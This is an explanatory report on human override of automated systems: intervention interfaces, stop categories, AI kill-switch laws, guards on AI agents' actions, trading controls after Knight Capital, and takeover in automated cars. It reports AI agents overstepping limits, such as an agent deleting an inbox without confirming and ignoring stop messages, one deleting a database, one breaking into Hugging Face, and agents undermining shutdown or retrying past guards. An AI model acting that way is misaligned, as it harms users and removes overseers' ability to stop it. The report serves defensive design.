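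*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a button that suspends a driving assistant for a preset time. The assistant then switches itself back on and signals that it has done so, so the driver doesn't have to remember to reactivate it. The idea goes back to a 2017 article in which Albrecht Schmidt and Herrmann described "intervention interfaces", which let a user temporarily change what an automated process does instead of shutting it down or letting it run unchanged. Herrmann extends the idea from moving machines to software that decides cases, such as insurance claims or warehouse orders.

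He argues that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption and restart are costly, so they let a bad process run or find ways around it. Some arithmetic shows why a cheaper control helps. Suppose stopping costs *C* whether or not there is a fault, and prevents harm *H* if there is one. If *p* is the probability of a fault, stopping is worthwhile when

*p × H > C*

In a hypothetical case where the harm would cost €50,000 and a full stop costs €5,000, the operator should stop only if a fault is more than 10% likely. If a pause costs €100, the threshold for pausing is only 0.2%, so the operator can pause on a suspicion and investigate afterwards. Judging the situation then no longer uses up the time available to intervene. This works only if the pause halts the harm as well as the software. If an oil tank is overfilling, for example, pausing the computer that controls it doesn't close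 the valve, so the tank keeps filling.

Herrmann sorts temporary interventions into six levels, according to how much planning they demand of the user:

| Level | What the user does | Example with a machine or device | Example with case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts, then lets the system resume | Halts automatic parking until some children have passed | Delays one order until a storm is over |
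| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Drives by hand past roadworks | Changes the quantity in one order |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Lowers the car's speed on a scenic road | Enters a rule that certain goods don't get priority |
| 4 | Makes a change to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see if it prevents a false alarm | Has a route planner avoid one road to see if transport gets faster |
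| 5 | Makes a change for a future period | Reduces garden watering for some days | Delays one type of order until the supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several processes that affect each other | Postpones several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds an order on which other deliveries depend |

The order follows from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions. Herrmann didn't test the order on users, but it is still useful for deciding where to put controls. Only levels 1 and 2 are likely to fit a time budget of a minute, so those controls belong on the main screen of an agent's interface, and the rest can be one click away.

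Level 4 instead teaches the operator what the system can and can't do. In one of Herrmann's examples, software warns that a pump is about to fail. The plant operator has a spare ready, so she deliberately ignores the warning to see whether it is correct and learns how far to trust the next one. This kind of experiment is sensible with replaceable equipment but not with patients.

### What the interface needs

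Herrmann lists several requirements for these controls. The user must be able to find the information needed to decide whether to intervene, without having to remember the system's earlier state. The controls must be as quick to reach as an emergency stop. The user must be able to end an intervention quickly and, if necessary, undo its effects. The system should also record each intervention, ideally with the reason, because frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that the system needs a permanent change, such as new settings for a brake assistant if drivers press the intervention button at every motorway entrance.

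The interface should also let the user intervene in the part of the system that has gone wrong. Herrmann imagines a self-parking car that is about to roll over the unpaved ground around a tree. The driver could take the wheel, tell the car to turn earlier, or stand next to the tree so the sensors register an obstacle. To choose well, she needs to know whether the car failed to detect the ground or detected it and misinterpreted it.

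Everyone affected must be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control in the meantime. This matters most in a takeover. If an operator takes over an agent's browser to correct an order form while the agent keeps clicking, they may submit the form twice. The program should block the agent's actions before it gives the operator control, and show that it has done so. When the operator hands the browser back, the agent has to read the page again because its record of the page is out of date.

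These requirements are plausible but have little evidence behind them. Herrmann says they were not derived from empirical studies. They come partly from general rules for designing user interfaces. He knows of individual controls, such as the party mode of a heating system, but no complete intervention interface. Laboratory studies are also difficult, because the controls deal with exceptional problems that researchers can't systematically reproduce.

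The design's automatic resumption doesn't transfer well to AI agents. It suits the brake assistant because leaving that protection off is dangerous. An agent that is deleting the wrong files is itself the hazard, so it shouldn't start again because a timer has run out. Herrmann also suggests that a system could be set up to end an intervention that might lead to danger, but in a malfunctioning agent this would let the faulty part override the operator. It would be safer to limit automatic resumption to protective functions and keep a suspended application paused until a person restarts it.

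### Three ways to stop a machine

Machinery engineers already distinguish between kinds of stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. It doesn't cover AI agents, so the last column is only an analogy:

| Stop category | What happens in a machine | Rough equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors and other moving parts goes off at once | End the program and revoke its credentials at once |
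| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, then the power goes off | Finish or reverse the current step, then do the same |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | Pause the agent and keep the session ready to resume |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Category 2 is only for ordinary stops. Under a second standard, ISO 13850, an emergency stop button must stay engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The brake assistant's timer works the opposite way, for the reason given above. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop also supplements guards and other protective measures but does not replace them.

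A Category 0 stop can be dangerous because it cuts the power. A heavy spindle without power may coast for a minute, although its motor could have braked it within seconds. An electromagnet that loses power drops whatever it is carrying. EU machinery law therefore requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

Software has the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between databases, and it deletes each record from the old one before writing it to the new one. If the operator ends the program between those two steps, that record is in neither database. A category 1 stop avoids this by finishing the current record first. But if an attacker has hijacked the agent and it is sending the records to a stranger, the operator needs to stop it before it finishes the current record. The right category depends on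 whether interrupting the current step or finishing it would do more harm, so an agent with access to important data probably needs both kinds of stop.

Many databases can make an abrupt stop less risky by grouping changes into a transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. If the agent moves each record in one transaction, an operator can stop it at any moment and the database returns to the last complete state. Transactions can't undo emails that have already gone out or requests that another company's system has accepted, so the program should show the operator a list of what was in progress when it stopped.

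### Each application needs its own safe state

A stop control should leave the system in a safe state, which may not be a complete halt. A driverless car that halts in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. An automated insulin pump should return to the steady rate that the patient's doctor set in advance rather than stop delivering insulin. The hospital's head scans can safely return to order of arrival, provided the staff can see that the sorting is off. A recruitment agent should hold all unsent emails.

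In each case the designer has to choose the safe state before a fault occurs, because nobody will work it out well during one. The choice also depends on who takes over the work. Reading scans in order of arrival is acceptable if enough radiologists are on duty to read them soon, but much less acceptable if one radiologist has forty scans to read at three in the morning. A safe state is therefore often safe only for a limited time, and the deployer should know how long and who has to act before that time ends.

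### Why the control must not depend on the AI

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to confirm before acting. It deleted messages without confirming. According to her posts on social media, she used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was on and stopped it there. The agent had handled a smaller test inbox well. She thought her real inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation to save space and lost her original instruction.

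Her messages from the phone reached the model as text, so they could work only if the model read, understood and followed them. An agent may not read a new message until it finishes a series of actions, and it may then misinterpret or ignore the message. Stopping the program on the computer worked because it didn't depend on the model, but the computer was somewhere else and she had only her phone at hand.

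A stop button, like an approval prompt, should act on the program that runs the agent's tool calls, not on the model. The operator should be able to reach it from any device on which they follow the agent's work. If the screen has only a chat box, an operator who types "stop" is only asking the model to stop, even though it looks like using a control.

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility as one of ten principles, separate from human oversight. The separation makes sense because a company can have an attentive operator without a working stop control, or the reverse. They also report that AI behaviour that undermines control has become a major challenge for safety testing, which is another reason not to make a stop control depend on the model's cooperation.

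Ending an agent's program may not stop its work, because the agent may have started other programs, scheduled tasks or passed work to other agents. Some products therefore cut off what an agent needs to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The company says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

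Such a product might not have saved the PocketOS database. It can't recall a request that another system has already accepted, and it may not cover a stray credential like the one the agent found there. Before buying such a switch, a deployer should find out which credentials the agent can reach.

The stop control also needs its own login and equipment, so that people can still reach it when the agent's login or servers are unavailable. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed against kill-switch legislation, opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The scenario is extreme, but an ordinary outage can also lock people out if the stop button shares the agent's servers and login.

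### Who holds the switch

The person who notices a fault in an AI system often doesn't control the means of stopping the system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could halt an AI system, from the physical hardware to the software through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" who have technical control there and may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. At every level, some actions are narrow and others affect far more people.

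With controls from the CSET explainer, the MuleSoft product and a recent bill in Congress, the choices look roughly like this. The last column gives the most likely owner:

| What someone can cut off | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Block one tool call | End all sessions | Deployer or software vendor |
| Credentials | Revoke one token | Block a company's whole account | Whoever issued them |
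| Access to the model | Suspend one user | Stop the model for everyone | The model's provider |
| Network connections | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Network operators |
| Computing power | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | The data centre's operator |

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the stop control needed depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can suspend the account. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without the company noticing, stopping it may take several broader measures and cooperation between those who control them. Responders first have to work out where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Afterwards, they have to check that it worked.

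Answering these questions during an incident uses up the time budget. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from a group that campaigns for such controls, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A deployer can at least settle these questions with its own suppliers in advance. According to TechTarget, some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch-like capabilities in their contracts. Such terms are especially useful for AI built into other business software, where the customer's only control may be to cancel the product.

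When a provider can't block one group of users, an order to do so can lead to a shutdown for everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein argues that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

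### Kill switches by law

Several American bills would create such a framework. The best known is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill and to one from Representative Kean. Lieu and Moran's bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if a company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

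The bill would require the department, when it writes the rules, to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. One of the listed measures is to move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which in effect gives them a safe state. A company that receives an emergency order would have to notify users as far as practicable and preserve the model and its operating data, which investigators would need.

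It is a weak form of timely override, though. The department can issue an emergency order only after it determines that a covered incident has occurred. If the incident is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the order comes too late for those victims. Other covered incidents, such as an AI system's interference with a shutdown instruction, may occur before anyone is hurt, so an order could still prevent harm. But companies have 15 days to report an incident, and the bill sets no deadline for a shutdown to take effect. It also doesn't expressly require anyone to test the switch beforehand. The department checks compliance only after the company confirms that it has carried out an order.

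The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, but the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their leadership, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

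California is considering a kill switch for the most advanced AI models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that it works. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend possible changes to the law, including this one. The order doesn't require a switch and calls only for an assessment of whether one is technically feasible and likely to be effective. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

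The order also mentions AI agents that hacked other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". In such cases, the longest delay is the time it takes to notice the hacking, and even a fast stop switch doesn't help until then.

The British government has refused to create a similar power. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied in September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC). A former OpenAI employee similarly argues in the Slovenian magazine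 Monitor that one country's switch can't work without the cooperation of the providers and the infrastructure behind them (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

This objection is strong when an attack comes from abroad, because cutting off British users doesn't stop a model that runs on foreign servers. It applies even more to models that anyone can download, since their developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that such models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. But the objection is weaker for the US, where several leading providers are based, and it doesn't apply to a British hospital or bank that needs to stop its own agent.

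Other objections concern who could misuse the power and whom a shutdown would hurt. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill partly addresses these concerns. An order must be proportionate, the department must report it to Congress, and the company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days. But asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and the request counts as refused if the department doesn't decide within five days. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last for days, and a hospital that relies on the model would need its backup during that time.

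Criminals could also try to use the stop switch. In 2024, researchers proposed building licences into AI chips. A regulator would renew the licences periodically and could use them to disable the chips remotely. The researchers acknowledged risks, which a report carried by Slashdot took to mean that a badly built switch could become a target for attackers. Requiring strong proof of identity, or the agreement of two people, would make such an attack harder but would also make it slower to stop the system.

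How much of that delay is acceptable depends on how much the switch shuts down. Anyone on a factory floor may hit an emergency stop without a password, because a false alarm stops production for only a few minutes. An operator should be able to pause a single agent just as freely. Shutting down a model that thousands of organisations use should require approval from more people and stronger evidence that it is needed. In both cases, restarting should be harder than stopping.

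## What can protect people when no operator is fast enough?

A stop button helps only if someone can press it before the harm is complete. Nobody can do that when one command deletes a database or a program makes more than a thousand trades a second. Designers then have four substitutes for a fast operator:

| Substitute | What triggers it | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated guard on each action | The action breaks a rule, or other software judges it dangerous | Blocks or holds the action | It misjudges the action, or the rule doesn't cover it |
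| Limit on size or rate | An amount or a count reaches a preset figure | Refuses further actions | A single action within the limit does all the harm |
| Deliberate delay | The action is of a listed type | Waits before the action takes effect | Nobody looks during the wait, or waiting does harm |
| Reversal | Someone discovers the harm | Restores the earlier state or makes amends | The earlier state is lost or unsafe, or people have already suffered |

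Stock trading firms needed such protection years before anyone used AI agents, and one of them showed what happens without it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges, so it wasn't AI in today's sense.

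*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), begins its account five days earlier, when Knight was installing new code on eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter responsible for this to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

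| Time on 1 August | Events |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server sends orders continuously. Senior staff see large positions building up in an internal account. |
| After 9:30 | Technicians look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activates Power Peg there too. |
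| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. From 212 customer orders, the software has made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

The first warning email came 89 minutes before the market opened, which left plenty of time to act. But Knight hadn't designed those emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

After 9:30 there was almost no time to intervene. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. The internal account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, which the software would have passed in less than a second at that rate.

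Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, so nothing happened when positions exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account combined several sources. Knight also had a guard against orders at extreme prices, but it didn't cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

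A connected limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some strategies used by one trading group.

### What trading rules require

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that systematically prevent orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with the wrong price or size, checking both individual orders and orders placed over a short period. The check over a short period matters because a runaway program can do great damage with orders that each look ordinary.

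Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires controls before an order goes out, real-time alerts during trading, and further checks afterwards. According to the FIX Trading Community, an industry standards body, the controls before trading include maximum order values and price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders outside a set price range. The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its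 unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, accepts a mix of procedures and switches as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset.

The EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation require exchanges and other trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, to manage volatility, and to be able to suspend a member or cancel its orders. These controls are a second barrier against a runaway program, and they don't depend on the firm that runs it.

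A kill function doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second on average, so an operator who stopped it after one minute would have left roughly 90,000 trades standing. The kill function would also have to keep the software from sending new orders. Most of the protection has to come from limits that apply before each order.

Most EU investment firms now have such limits, according to a summary by the EU regulator ESMA carried in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). ESMA and national authorities had reviewed the controls together after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. But ESMA (2026) still listed these controls among the areas where national supervisors' practices had diverged, and it published a briefing to bring them closer together. The briefing covers hard and soft blocks,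 according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. A hard block rejects an order outright. A soft block usually lets an authorised person release the order, so it relies on a human decision again and has all the weaknesses of an approval prompt.

### Guards that judge an agent's actions

An order to buy shares has a price and a quantity that software can compare with a limit. A command to delete a folder or share a file may have neither, so a guard has to judge whether the action is dangerous and whether the user wanted it. In Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model makes that judgement. A fast filter checks the action first, and a slower review looks again at whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the filter alone and the two together:

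| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The product uses both stages, so the second column applies. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

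In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

If one action in 1,000 overreaches, these rates mean that only about one block in six is justified. That many false alarms would soon exhaust a person's patience, but here a wrong block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the program if there is no user interface. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 mistaken refusals, so a session that reaches that limit is worth checking. The rule counts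 only refusals, so it does not stop an agent whose first destructive command gets through.

Anthropic considers the guard a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks. It concedes that the guard is arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully, and it calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

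That assessment seems right. If an agent tried something destructive on a company's live database once a month, a guard that missed 17% of such attempts would let one through about every six months. Most people don't review commands that carefully, though, and Anthropic's own testers approved dangerous ones. It therefore makes sense to use the guard for most of an agent's work and save people's attention for the few actions that nobody can undo.

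The coding tool Cursor has a similar guard. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the guard blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses, which is the number a deployer most needs.

They did look for cases in which the guard's verdict changed on a rerun. Such changes matter because an agent may try again after a refusal. If a guard has an independent 80% chance of blocking a harmful action on each attempt, an agent that tries up to three times will get through about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Such a guard therefore needs to involve a person after a few refusals.

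### Limits and delays

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for when an agent should stop and ask:

*ask a person if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is the lowest acceptable probability, and *B* is the most the agent may spend per purchase on its own. The spending limit is easy to enforce, but an agent can easily get around it, even by accident. For example, an agent with a limit of €500 can make a hundred purchases of €499 without asking anyone.

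A limit on the rate closes this gap and puts a ceiling on the damage:

*largest possible harm = harm per action × actions per hour × hours until someone intervenes*

An agent limited to €500 per purchase and four purchases an hour can waste at most €6,000 if someone checks it at least every three hours. A deployer can also calculate what rate to allow from the loss it could bear and the slowest response it expects, rather than the average. The same reasoning applies to non-financial harm. If a recruitment agent may send only 20 rejections an hour, an operator who spots a fault after half an hour has ten applicants to contact rather than 300.

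Several agents can each stay within their own limit and together do far more harm than anyone intended. This is why the SEC's rule requires brokers to limit their total exposure as well as each customer's. A rate limit also can't prevent a single drastic action, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

A deliberate delay suits that kind of action. Unlike with an approval prompt, the action goes ahead if nobody responds before the delay ends, so the delay protects people only if someone receives a notice and reads it. Knight in effect had an 89-minute delay and 97 notices, but neither helped.

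### Holding one step without stopping the rest

If every held action stops an agent completely, its users will want fewer holds. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend pausing only the steps that depend on a held action.

Suppose an agent is working through a company's invoices and needs approval to pay a supplier €60,000. It also plans to email the supplier a confirmation, pay another supplier €200 and file some receipts. The agent can file the receipts while it waits for approval, but it can't send the email yet because the email must include the large payment's reference number. The €200 payment is less obviously connected to the large one, but both come from the same bank account. If the balance is €60,100, making the small payment first will cause the large one to fail.

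Software can find both kinds of dependency. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the program that runs the agent's tools builds a graph of the planned steps. It links two steps if one uses the other's result or changes something that the other reads or changes. The second kind of link requires each tool to declare what it affects. Nannini and colleagues would suspend only steps that need the held action's output, so the €200 payment would go ahead. A stricter rule that suspends steps with either kind of link is safer, but the software will miss the conflict if the payment tool doesn't declare that it draws on the shared account.

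A held action can also become outdated while it waits for approval. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete action, including the amount and the recipient, and later executes exactly that, so the agent can't change what the person approved. The agent continues with other work in the meantime. But by the time a payment is approved, a colleague may have already paid the invoice, for example. Nannini and colleagues want the software to check the dependent steps against current data before they run. The held payment needs the same check, and if it no longer makes sense, the software should ask again.

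### Restoring a state and making amends

Reversal can mean either restoring or compensating. Restoring puts a system back as it was, as when a company reloads a deleted database from a backup. Compensating tries to make up for the harm without undoing it, as when a company refunds a payment by making a second one in the other direction.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents should clean up after causing harm. In one test case, an agent has posted a file with sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. This restores the computer system to the state it should be in, but anyone who opened the file in the meantime still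 knows what was in it, and the company can only inform the affected employees and make amends.

A program can check a restoration by comparing the system before and after, but no similar check exists for compensation because people disagree about what a good remedy is. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 judgements comparing two recovery plans, and had two people judge 130 of the pairs. Agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. An agent that follows this average preference may still choose a remedy that the person it harmed would reject.

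Li and colleagues then built 50 clean-up tasks on a simulated Linux desktop and trained a small model to choose among ten plans that an agent proposed. They estimate that people would prefer the result to the unaided agent's work about 67% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the harm either clean-up repaired. The researchers also assumed that the harm had already been detected, and detection is often the hardest part. They warn that some harm is irreversible and that easy recovery could tempt companies to neglect prevention.

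Knight's trades show how far such harm can spread. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Someone would have to identify the investors who lost money before compensating them, even if there were enough money to do so.

### Unforeseen faults and badly chosen limits

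Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that stops and rollbacks will work for agents. A kill switch that reacts to certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. A rollback requires a known safe state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none.

Knight's technicians rolled back the seven healthy servers by removing the new code, which made things worse because the old software contained the fault. An organisation should therefore test the state it plans to return to before it needs to roll back.

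The argument about kill switches is weaker where software can count the harm, such as money lost, messages sent or records deleted. A $2 million limit connected to Knight's order software would have worked even though nobody foresaw Power Peg restarting. But a counter would not catch an agent that gives a patient dangerous advice in a single message.

Another objection is that guards only move the oversight problem to whoever sets the thresholds. In Anthropic's results, the fast filter alone would miss far fewer overreaching actions but block about 21 times as many harmless ones. Anthropic's engineers decided which of these errors users would face, although users can add their own rules. A bad threshold also does more damage than a careless operator, because it causes the same error every time.

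Setting a threshold in advance does only move the problem, but this is still worthwhile. The person who sets it has days to decide, can test it on past records and can ask a colleague to check it. An operator facing a runaway program has none of these advantages. The benefit is lost if nobody is responsible for the threshold. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined a sample of firms that trade by algorithm and found weaknesses that included unclear ownership of trade controls, according to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

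Knight could have found its gap earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but, the SEC found, didn't consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from its other systems. Someone assigned to check those systems would have had about nine months to connect the $2 million limit.

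## How does human override work in automated cars?

An automated car brakes for an obstacle by itself, because at 130 km/h it covers 36 metres a second and nobody could approve each decision. People still have to intervene when the car makes a wrong decision or can't make one at all. How they do this depends on which of three arrangements the car uses:

| Arrangement | Who intervenes | What prompts them | What happens if they do nothing |
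|---|---|---|---|
| Constant supervision | A driver who must watch the road throughout | What they see for themselves | The car may carry on with its mistake |
| Takeover request | A driver who may do something else until the car needs them | A warning from the car | The car stops by itself |
| Driverless service | A remote assistant, or police and firefighters at the scene | A question from the car, or a call from outside | The car waits or pulls over, but if its software hasn't detected a problem it drives on |

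Engineers call these levels 2, 3 and 4 of driving automation.

### A driver who must watch constantly

Many new cars can steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets approval rules for such "driver control assistance systems". The driver has the best controls of anyone in the table, because the wheel and pedals are within reach and work immediately. Noticing a fault is harder, since the car may give no warning of a mistake it hasn't detected.

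A car travelling at 110 km/h needs about 67 metres to stop under hard braking at 7 m/s². If its software fails to detect a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead, the driver has the remaining 33 metres, or just over one second, to notice and react. An attentive driver might manage that, but watching a car that rarely errs is dull work, like that of Bainbridge's plant operators.

Carmakers add monitors that check whether the driver is paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists the limitations of these monitors among the safety issues in crashes involving Ford's partial automation, along with alcohol and deficiencies in how Ford implemented the system. A camera that checks only where the driver is looking can't establish that the driver is sober or has understood the scene ahead. The board also criticised the lack of any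 federal requirement to record data in such cars. Without these data, it is hard to learn how often drivers intervene too late.

### A driver who must respond to a request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. The driver doesn't have to supervise, and may use the car's screen for other things where national law allows it, but must be ready to take over.

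The car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, or a failure in its own system. If it knows about the problem in advance, as with the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, an unanswered request would proceed roughly like this, assuming that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally aims for:

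| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a warning, adds sound or vibration, and suspends other activities on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, including vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins to stop, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The car stops on the hard shoulder if it can get there safely, and otherwise in its lane. It must not move off again without manual input.

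The car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop, though after a severe failure it may begin immediately. During those ten seconds the car keeps driving, and it must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle and brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. Like the nuclear rule on the first half hour, the design does not rely on a person to prevent an accident during this period.

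The car must also check that the driver can respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. If the driver falls asleep, the car could therefore take 55 seconds or more to begin stopping. If the driver's seat is empty, the car requests a takeover after one second.

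### Touching the wheel and driving well

In experiments, most drivers take over well within ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already taken over in the same experiment. Times also varied more in conditions with longer averages.

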